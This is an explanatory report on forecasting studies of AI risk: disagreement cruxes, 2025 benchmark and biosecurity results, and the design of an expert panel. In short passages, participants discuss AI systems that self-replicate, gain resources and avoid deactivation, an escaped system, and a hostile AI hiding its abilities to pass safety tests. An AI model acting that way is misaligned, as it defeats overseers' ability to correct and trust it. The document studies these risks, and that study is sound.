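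Even this one-point narrowing depends on whose probabilities we use. With Yael's own 31.5% chance of a yes, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because she cannot expect her own risk estimate to fall on average. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9. So the narrowing comes from Blake's belief that Yael is too confident of a yes and will probably have to lower her risk estimate. A panel that followed this pair to 2030 would test that belief as much as the importance of the crux.

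The group medians follow a similar pattern. The median concerned participant put the chance of a yes at 25% and would lower their risk estimate to 22.78% after a no. The median skeptic put the chance of a yes at 1%. Skeptics' median risk estimate after a yes was also 1%, ten times their starting estimate, although an appendix to the report describes their median update as a rise from 0.1% to 0.25%.

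If the concerned group is right about how likely a yes is, the skeptics stand to learn far more from the questions than they think. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities of a yes, the METR crux rose from the eighth most informative question for the skeptics to the second.

Participants also disagreed about what a yes would mean. Kim, a skeptic, would raise their estimate from 0.02% to 5%, because self-copying AI could turn into a virus that nobody can track down. Ume, who is concerned, would lower theirs from 60% to 3%. Ume reasons that a hostile system clever enough to pass such a test would probably hide its abilities, so a system that openly demonstrates them is probably friendly. James, a skeptic, points out that models might only barely meet all three conditions, and that a yes would lead people to work harder on safeguards.

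The wording allows such differences. Two skeptics suspected that safety organisations would announce a yes too readily. Others saw the third condition as the obstacle. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the forum LessWrong argued that one criterion is much harder than the rest for models designed for specialised hardware, and that humans would need a team of engineers to meet it. Two concerned participants also thought that avoiding deactivation was harder than copying or acquiring resources.

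### What each group wanted to know

Each group would learn more from finding out whether people like themselves had changed their minds than from the METR crux or any other question.

| Question, answered by 2030 | Percent of max, skeptics | Percent of max, concerned | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts AI risk at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% | −0.57% |
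| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0% | 2.43% | +10.33% |
| Top superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% | 0% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other and it lasts a year | 0.00% | 2.04% | −2.11% |
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 0.90% | 1.35% | −5.35% |
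| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.01% | 1.51% | +1.95% |

(*Alignment* is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. All the figures are medians, so those in one row may come from different people.)

Skeptics wanted to know whether anyone could build the means of killing everybody, and whether real AI systems had sought power. Concerned participants already thought dangerous systems were likely and wanted to know whether researchers could make them safe. Some popular topics did not yield questions that would change minds. For example, learning whether the US economy grows by 4% a year until 2030 would not change the median estimate in either group. Several participants noted that growth had reached that rate before, such as in the late 1990s.

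The question about alignment researchers is the most informative for the concerned group and also the most divergent overall. Riley, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 30%, would fall to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic whose estimate is close to zero, wouldn't change hers either way. Both think the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, so the most likely result is that Riley becomes more worried and the gap between the two grows from 30 points to about 34.

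Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants treated a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign that convincing evidence had turned up, rather than simply planning to copy their peers. Gus, a skeptic, said he might not follow the alignment researchers if they changed their view, because they think very differently from him and don't convince him now.

This makes peers' opinions an awkward crux. If superforecasters become more worried by 2030, the question won't show why. Using peers' opinions as a crux also creates a problem when panel members can see one another's forecasts. A few early changes could spread through the group without any further evidence, and the later changes would look like independent reactions to events.

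### Why one answer closes so little of the gap

One explanation for the 5% figure is that events before 2030 have little bearing on what these people think about 2100. The skeptics' answers support this, since none of the 37 questions had an answer that would raise the median skeptic's estimate above 1.5%. One question described two AI-caused disasters within three years, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing at least $10 billion of damage. If both happened, the median skeptic would put the risk at 1.3%.

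Many skeptics expect AI to become dangerous, but much later than the concerned group does. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI will cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad for most people within the next thousand years. But the concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, and the skeptics put most of it afterwards. The skeptics' view is therefore compatible with either a quiet decade or a fairly alarming one. 80,000 Hours made the skeptics' long-run worry the main theme of its discussion of the research.

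The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. Skeptics tended to reason from how rarely the world changes quickly, and to doubt theories with many steps. Concerned participants thought past rates of change are a poor guide to something as new as AI, and that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. A single result from METR is unlikely to settle which way of thinking works better.

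The alternative explanation is that the questions were not good enough, and that FRI never measured their combined effect. It asked how each participant would react to one answer at a time, but by 2030 participants will have dozens of answers. If each of ten questions removed 5% of the disagreement that the others left, together they would remove about 40%, but if all ten measured the same thing, they would remove little more than 5%. FRI's results cannot distinguish these cases.

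There are several signs that the questions were poor. The question about two disasters appeared in both a flash version and an in-depth version. In the flash version, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate of AI risk to 37% after a yes. After about an hour's thought, the median answer was 17%, which meant that a yes would lower the estimate instead of raising it sharply. Individual answers to the in-depth version ranged from 6% to 90%. If participants predict opposite updates after ten minutes and after an hour, it is hard to know which prediction to compare with a real update in 2030.

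The question of whether world output will rise by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 had a similar problem. A yes would make ten participants more worried and eight less worried, and would not change the views of four. Vincent, who is concerned, reasoned that AI able to produce such growth might also be able to destroy the world. Stella, also concerned, noticed that the rules excluded output from AI outside human control. She concluded that a yes would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems, and in that case she would put the risk at 1%.

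The small sample adds to the uncertainty. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly redrew groups of eleven from their participants, the top few questions for the concerned group kept their places, but much of the skeptics' ranking was noise. They also asked participants only for their estimate after a yes, and calculated the estimate after a no from the other answers. For the METR crux, most of the effect comes from a no, so the key predicted updates are numbers that no participant stated. They discarded 13 of 647 sets of forecasts because the numbers were inconsistent or implied an implausible certainty.

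FRI's example of Alice and Bob shows that two people can disagree a lot and still have a nearly perfect crux, as long as they agree on what each answer would mean. FRI's suggestion that a strong single crux may be impossible in such cases, because people who had one would already disagree less, therefore does not hold in general. The skeptics and the concerned participants mostly did not agree on what the answers would mean. If the METR crux resolved yes, their median answers would still be 1% and 25%. More precise wording might help James and Kim imagine the same event, but it would have to help a great deal to close a gap that large.

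Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate above 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. This limit holds no matter how many questions are combined. By the skeptics' own forecasts, any large convergence by 2030 will almost certainly come from the concerned group becoming less worried. The skeptics could still become much more worried, but only if the next few years go very differently from how they expect.

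### Later searches for stronger cruxes

In FRI's Conditional Trees project, published in 2024, researchers used forecasts from AI experts to link questions in a tree of conditional probabilities that would be as informative as possible about AI risk. Some of the ideas considered in the 2023 collaboration came from this project.

A tree of questions can show how a second answer would change the effect of the first, which a list of separate cruxes leaves out. Suppose Marta's crux resolves yes, which would raise her forecast from 5% to 14%. The next question might be whether the company regained control of the escaped system within a week. If she thinks the chances are even, her 14% could be the average of 3% if it did and 25% if it didn't. If the company regained control, she would end up at 3%, below where she started, exactly as her fuller forecasts implied. Someone who had asked her only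 about the escape would have expected a rise of 9 points.

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey with FRI that broke the path from AI progress to catastrophe into shorter steps. Eight people with experience forecasting AI and ten superforecasters considered whether AI would speed up its own development. The survey defined this as a tripling of the pace of progress, with "effective compute" growing as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute accounts for both computing power and the efficiency of the methods used. If a new model uses twice the computing power of the last one and its methods need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

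The experts gave this a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters gave it 8%. The researchers then asked both groups to suppose that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. Supposing that AI had beaten people at roughly day-long research tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027.

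This result measures something different from the METR crux result of 2023, though it looks far more successful. The 2023 figure averages the narrowing over both possible answers, yes and no, while the pilot figure covers only the case in which AI succeeds at the month-long projects. How much narrowing to expect beforehand therefore depends on how likely that success is. The pilot's questions are also much more closely related, since research skill directly affects the pace of research, whereas the 2023 participants had to judge what a safety test implied about the fate of humanity. The pilot had 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and METR treats the numbers as only suggestive.

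In the pilot, the two groups also estimated whether faster progress would lead to harm, and they still disagreed. The four extreme events they considered included a disaster on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When they supposed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the superforecasters' rose very little in absolute terms. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived and would change the world's use of energy. The superforecasters were split on this, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent most of the damage.

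## 2025: The first answers come in

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from FRI's 2022 tournament had answers. They covered AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) and other measures of AI progress, along with bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. FRI published its analysis that September. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the participants gave these probabilities to what AI systems went on to achieve:

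| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts came closer on all four, but they too thought each result less likely than not. If the four results were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of seeing all of them, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. Those odds exaggerate the error because the same general improvement in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, probably explains most of all four results. A forecaster who underestimated that improvement would do badly on every question.

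Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Someone who discounted the experts' AI forecasts because their hydrogen forecasts were too optimistic would therefore have been less accurate on AI.

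### How FRI compared the forecasters

FRI scored the participants' accuracy and reported the differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores vary from person to person. If the scores follow a bell curve, a participant one standard deviation above the average is at about the 84th percentile.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the 3rd percentile, so the participants clearly had some skill.

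The experts' lead on AI could easily disappear in an overall average. Under the log score that Rosenberg and colleagues used to rank cruxes, for example, a forecaster who gave the olympiad result 8.6% receives −1.07, and one who gave it 2.3% receives −1.64. Both do badly, since a forecast of 50% would have received −0.30. The gap of about half a point between them comes from only one of 38 questions, and the superforecasters did better on some of the others.

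Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

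The no-change algorithm did well on questions about the years up to 2025, but that is no reason to trust it on extinction. Humanity has never gone extinct, so the algorithm would put the risk of extinction by 2100 at zero. A person can also build a good short-run record by expecting little to change, and such a record is weak evidence of how well they judge an unprecedented danger.

### Accuracy and worry about 2100

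FRI also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-run risks. If accurate forecasters had mostly been on the worried side or mostly on the calm side, outsiders would have had some reason to trust that side about 2100. FRI divided the participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their median risk estimates. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

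This is better evidence against a strong link than against a weak one. With 169 participants, chance alone would often produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. The accuracy scores are also imperfect measures of skill. If luck accounted for half of their variation, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and worry would show up as only about 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero in a group this size.

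The overall score also includes topics that have little to do with AI. Someone who worries about AI because they expect fast progress might have done well on the mathematics benchmarks and badly on hydrogen, and so ranked in the middle. A score based only on AI questions would be more relevant to the dispute, but there are so few of these questions, and their outcomes are so correlated, that it would mostly show who had expected language models to improve quickly.

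None of this shows whether anybody changed their mind. The correlation compares different people, using their estimates from the tournament. It would be the same if every superforecaster had tripled their risk estimate on the day of the olympiad result or if none of them had changed it.

FRI does not appear to have asked the whole group for new risk estimates after 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 31 October 2022 as the date participants stopped updating. The eleven skeptics in the 2023 collaboration did give new estimates, but that was two years before the olympiad result, and the question had changed from extinction to existential catastrophe, which is a broader category.

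Even with a second round in 2025, researchers would have needed to know how much each participant had thought a gold medal that year, rather than in 2030 or 2035, would change their estimate.

The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. FRI hopes to learn from this batch whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views of long-run risk, which would again be evidence about whose estimate to trust.

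### A biological threshold, crossed early

FRI's July 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, came closer to a test, because participants said in advance how particular AI results would change their estimates. The study concerned the risk that language models ("LLMs") might help someone cause an epidemic. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios about what the models could do.

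About three in five of the experts had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. These were some of their median answers:

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
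| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on the models and on the sale of synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are measures to stop people from tricking a model into giving forbidden help, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. The experts thought these together would undo most of the added risk.

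The second and third rows are in an odd order. A good score on a written test matters mainly as a sign that AI might help people make viruses, yet the experts gave a slightly higher risk for the good score (1.5%) than for AI actually helping people make viruses (1.25%). The 1.5% is a rough estimate, and with 46 experts, the difference may mean nothing. Some experts may also have had trained biologists in mind, who could get more out of a high-scoring model than a non-expert could.

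The test in the second row is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with virology experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants did not expect an AI system to match the top team on it until after 2030. Because the experts attached so much risk to that result, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio checked how existing models compared. OpenAI's o3 had already reached the threshold by April 2025. FRI thinks models had probably also reached a second threshold, for strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

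The median expert's predicted update is a rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. The scenario put the result in the first quarter of 2026, but it came a year early. That gives people more time to misuse the models before 2028, so the timing is no reason to expect a smaller rise.

This crux resembles the rare, alarming version of Marta's. An expert with exactly these two estimates must have thought a yes at most 20% likely, or the estimates would be inconsistent. The question resolved yes within months of the survey.

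But nobody seems to have measured how much the forecasters actually changed their estimates. FRI's published accounts of the study include no second round of forecasts from the same 68 people after they learned about o3. They may have raised their estimates fivefold, or decided that the test had been a poor crux.

### What happened when novices used the models

There were good reasons to question the test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which people with very little laboratory experience tried some of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies what AI can do in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

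Active Site randomly assigned 153 participants to two groups. Both could search the internet, and one could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off. These models included o3, which had matched the virologists. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with a laboratory and a stock of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no protocols and nobody to ask. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

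The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing an adeno-associated virus, a type not known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial could have missed a sizeable effect, so it doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were far fewer successes. If language models really doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial like this would have detected the difference only 36% of the time.

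Other results suggest that the models helped a little. Of the people who had them, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the rest, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The gap was wider and statistically significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, but this was one of several comparisons. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that access to the models makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

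The transcripts suggest why models that score so well on written tests did not help more. The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often made mistakes when analysing sequences and choosing fragments for DNA assembly. Experts write the questions in tests like the virology one, in technical language, and can usually recognise a bad answer, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

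The virology crux therefore resolved yes without settling what the experts cared about. The test showed that a model could match the best virologists at written troubleshooting, but not whether it could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The trial only partly answered that question, even for the models of mid-2025. Active Site made the trial easier than a real attempt by providing the materials, simplifying some of the work and testing each task separately. But newer models and more practised users could do better than the participants did. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may be the people some of the experts were worried about.

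An expert who predicted a rise to 1.5% could therefore reasonably end up much lower. Suppose their 1.5% was the average of two equally likely cases, a risk of 2.8% if skill on the test carries over to novices in a laboratory and 0.2% if it doesn't. If they thought the trial had shown conclusively that it doesn't, they should now be at 0.2%, below where they began. The trial was too small to show that, so they should be somewhere between 0.2% and 1.5%.

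This explanation can also be a convenient excuse. The best check is what the person said beforehand, as it was for the political experts who said that an event had almost happened. An expert who had already called the virology test a weak guide to laboratory work should have predicted a much smaller rise than the one to 1.5%.

### Sixty-five forecasters, asked twice

Forecasters in a separate sample did update after learning the trial's results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and other FRI staff, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the results were known, all 77 forecast the trial's outcome and the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Three months later, 65 of them learned the results and answered again.

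Most had expected the models to help more in the laboratory than they did. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with both the internet and language models. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. The samples are small, and none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Still, the forecasters in the tournament had made the opposite error, underestimating how fast AI would improve on benchmarks.

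The outbreak in this survey was one that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. This is how the estimates changed:

| Group | Lowered | Unchanged | Raised | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All who answered twice (65) | 26 | 30 | 9 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The 15 who forecast the trial best | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0.18% | 0.10% |
| The other 50 (by subtraction) | 20 | 22 | 8 | – | – |

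Almost half of the forecasters did not change their estimates. Of those who did, about three in four lowered them, as one would expect after the models' disappointing result.

The forecasters who were more wrong about the trial, and so had more to be surprised about, do not seem to have been more likely to change their view of the risk. Of the 15 best forecasters of the trial, 40% lowered their risk estimate, as did 40% of the other 50. Fifteen people are too few to show that the two rates are equal.

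The move from 0.3% to 0.2% is also weak evidence. A footnote by Parry and colleagues implies that the first-round median was 0.2% for all 77 people and 0.3% only for the 65 who returned, although their main text gives 0.3% for the full group. If the footnote is right, leaving out twelve people changed the median by as much as the trial did. The counts of people who raised or lowered their forecasts are better evidence, because they compare the same people in both rounds and do not depend on a single middle forecast.

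It is hard to say how much of the movement the trial caused. In the second survey, the forecasters learned one another's forecasts along with the results, and their risk estimates were much closer together. Some may have moved towards the group rather than in response to the trial. Other news during the three months between surveys may also have affected their estimates, and no comparison group answered twice without seeing the results.

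FRI designed the survey partly to record in advance how the forecasters would react to different outcomes. In principle, this allows a comparison of their predicted and actual updates, but the published figures allow only a rough one. The forecasters considered a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the people using language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% of them succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did, and 1.3% if half of the people using language models succeeded.

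On those figures, someone who had expected about 25% and then learned that the answer was 5% should cut their estimate by up to 57%. The cut should be smaller if they care mainly about the ratio between the two groups, since most had expected language models to roughly double the success rate, not multiply it by five. The median estimate fell by a third, which is within the range one might expect. But the figures concern different models and combine medians that may belong to different people, so they cannot show whether individual forecasters changed their estimates as they had said they would.

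The forecasters cut their estimates of outbreak risk by much less than their estimates of whether novices could complete the full process of making a virus. That makes sense if they think technical skill is only one of the things an attacker would need to cause an epidemic, or that most of the risk comes from trained people and from laboratory accidents, which the definition of a human-caused outbreak includes.

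The new sample's starting median was 0.3%, the same as the old baseline, even though the new survey defined an outbreak slightly more broadly. FRI first heard about the trial in August 2025, so the survey came at least four months after o3 had matched the virologists. If the experts in the July study had been right about how they would react, people who knew about o3 should have given something closer to 1.5%. The comparison shows no sign of that fivefold rise, but like any repeated cross-section, it is limited because the two samples contained different mixtures of people. Some of the new forecasters may not have heard about the virology result, and others may have expected safeguards to offset it.

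After seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 7% of people with language models to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. If a quarter of the people with language models succeeded in a repeat, the result would greatly surprise almost all the forecasters, who have already estimated how much it should change the risk.

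## 2025: How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is built

The forecasters who learned the results of the novice trial answered only twice, three months apart, and about a single result. FRI began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey the same people about AI roughly once a month for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the method and the first three waves in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Those waves covered AI progress in general, AI in science, and the adoption and social effects of AI. They knew of only one earlier repeated sample of AI experts, which other researchers had assembled by matching people's answers across separate surveys.

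### Who is on the panel

FRI wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI, so it listed candidates in four professions. The computer scientists were highly cited or had written top-rated conference papers. The economists included specialists in new technology. The industry list covered contributors to leading AI models and staff at well-funded AI companies, and the policy list covered researchers at think tanks. Invited experts could also recommend others, which led to 172 more invitations.

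339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry experts and 68 economists. FRI also recruited superforecasters and members of the public, most of whom had taken part in its earlier studies.

| Group | People | Pay per survey | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $166.67 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83.33 | 90 minutes |
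| Members of the public | about 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

The superforecasters worked twice as long as the experts and received half as much money. They were also much easier to recruit, since FRI invited 67 and got 60. Of the 4,013 people on its expanded lists of experts, 280 completed a survey, or about 7%. Most of the other 59 experts presumably came through recommendations.

A low response rate matters if the people who join have different views from those who don't. Murphy and colleagues found that about 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with using resources to do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. They defined such ties broadly, to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of the invited experts but only 8% of those who responded.

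To correct for this, FRI gives more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, so that the weighted panel roughly matches the original lists in age, experience, gender, education, continent and these two affiliations. It also gives the four professions equal weight. The weighting usually left the median forecast unchanged, and never moved it by more than 0.38 standard deviations. But it can correct only for characteristics that FRI recorded. It treats two economists of the same age and background as interchangeable, even if one joined because she finds AI exciting and the other declined because he thinks it is a fad.

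Besides the flat fee, FRI offers prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued explanations. It scores accuracy with *proper scoring rules*, under which people do best on average by stating what they believe. If the penalty is the squared error, for example, someone who thinks an event is 20% likely can expect a penalty of 0.16 for saying 20% and 0.20 for saying 0%. Accuracy prizes can do little to encourage honest forecasts about 2040, because nobody will be able to score those forecasts for many years.

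### How many people keep answering

The second wave ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part (97 in policy, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 in industry), along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by 4% between the second and third. These figures don't quite fit with the 277, because a 23% fall to that number would mean that about 360 experts completed the first survey, more than the 339 who completed any survey. The 277 may include people who answered only some of the questions.

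Panels normally lose the most people at the start, and 4% is a modest loss for one month. But if the panel lost 4% every month, and nobody who skipped a survey came back, 39% of the experts would be gone after a year. A comparison over that period would have to use the matched sample, and the experts who remained might be unusually interested in AI.

Keeping people on the panel also costs money. At Wave 2's level of participation, the flat fees come to about $59,000 per survey, or $1.4 million over two years of monthly surveys. Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant of $1,071,000 for the panel, which would not cover the fees alone. Craig Falls also supported the research.

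### One question, from wording to answer

Each survey has five or six forecasting questions. One question in Wave 2 was how likely AI is to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics. FRI gave the panelists this background, told them that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven by July 2025, and showed them the rules for resolving the question. The panelists then gave a probability for each date and explained their reasoning in writing.

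The median expert gave 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. Experts disagreed a lot about 2040, with a quarter giving about 30% or less and another quarter giving about 81% or more.

In their written explanations, many of those with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts often pointed out that only one problem had been solved in 25 years, or doubted that current AI systems could come up with the new concepts a solution would need.

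Panelists also read the rules differently. AI's contribution counts as substantial only if the result was "likely not producible without AI", but many panelists with high forecasts were willing to count any meaningful speed-up. The Clay Institute also waits at least two years after a solution is published before it awards a prize, and many panelists with low forecasts thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet. Two people with the same view of AI could therefore give quite different forecasts. If one of them read the rules more carefully the next time, they would change their forecast without changing their view of AI.

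Because of the wait, news can also arrive before the question formally resolves, as partial evidence did with Marta's crux. A convincing proof would give panelists good reason to raise their forecasts at once, perhaps years before the resolution.

Because the question has three dates, a panelist's answers imply how their forecast should change if an early date passes without a solution, and FRI did not need to ask for this separately. Someone who gave the median answers thinks there is a 20% chance of a solution by 2030, a 40% chance of a first solution in the following decade, and a 40% chance of none by 2040. If 2030 passes without a solution, only the last two cases remain, and they are equally likely, so the forecast for 2040 should fall from 60% to 50%, other things being equal. Researchers could do this calculation for every panelist and compare the result with what that person says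 in 2031. The calculation works only because a solution by 2030 also counts as a solution by 2040. A proof by 2030 would not settle any part of whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, so researchers would still need conditional forecasts for that question.

### Ranges, medians and starting points

When a question asks for a quantity, FRI usually collects three numbers from each person: a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. The person thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the median, and gives it a one-in-four chance of falling below the 25th percentile and the same chance of exceeding the 75th.

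One question was what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The typical expert's three answers were 9%, 18% and 28%. FRI's headline forecast of 18% is the median of the experts' median forecasts.

The panelists saw a starting point of 2% for this question, based on an early version of a study of workers. A later version estimated the share for November 2024 at 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. If FRI repeats the question with the new figure, some panelists may raise their forecasts just because the starting point has doubled.

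A question about FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, has a similar difficulty. FRI asked for the highest score any AI system would reach by the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The best score was 19% at the time of the survey, and the median expert expected 75% by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a result of 40.7% for the end of 2025, but for a different forecasting survey. That survey listed a best score of 24% after OpenAI announced o3, before LEAP began. Since a record score can't fall, the two surveys must have used different measurements or different versions of the test. LEAP's answer depends on which measurement or version its rules specify.

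### Disagreement and uncertainty

With three numbers from each expert, FRI can estimate how much of the variation in forecasts comes from experts disagreeing with one another, and how much from each expert being unsure. It fits a smooth probability distribution to each person's three answers and pools the distributions. It then uses a standard result in statistics:

total variance = average of each expert's own variance + variance of the experts' mean forecasts

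For work hours in 2030, the pooled distribution has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Experts' own uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance, and disagreement between experts accounts for the other 47%. The standard deviation is about 16 points within a typical expert's forecast and about 15 points across the experts' mean forecasts. Across all the questions that collected ranges, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to uncertainty and 51% to disagreement.

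These shares depend partly on the shapes of the distributions FRI fits, because three numbers give little information about what a person thinks of extreme outcomes. They also don't apply when forecasters give a single probability, as researchers usually ask them to do for catastrophe.

Surveying the same people matters more when experts disagree. If FRI asked the work-hours question in two separate random samples of 277 experts, and answers had a standard deviation of 15 points, the two averages would typically differ by about 1.3 points by chance. If FRI instead surveyed the same 277 people twice, and their individual changes had a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance error in the average change would be about 0.3 points. A real shift of 1 point would be fairly clear in the repeated survey but easy to miss with separate samples.

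How far experts should move their forecasts in response to news depends partly on how uncertain they already were. Two experts might both give a median forecast of 18%, one with a range of 16% to 20% and the other with a range of 9% to 28%. The same news should usually move the second expert further. The second expert might also learn a lot without changing their median, for example by narrowing their range to between 15% and 21%. A researcher who compared only the medians would miss that change.

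### Three scenarios and a vote

In Wave 1, FRI described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a useful assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and make a three-minute song as good as a record label's. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help.
- **Moderate progress:** AI's abilities fall between those in the other two scenarios.
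- **Rapid progress:** AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

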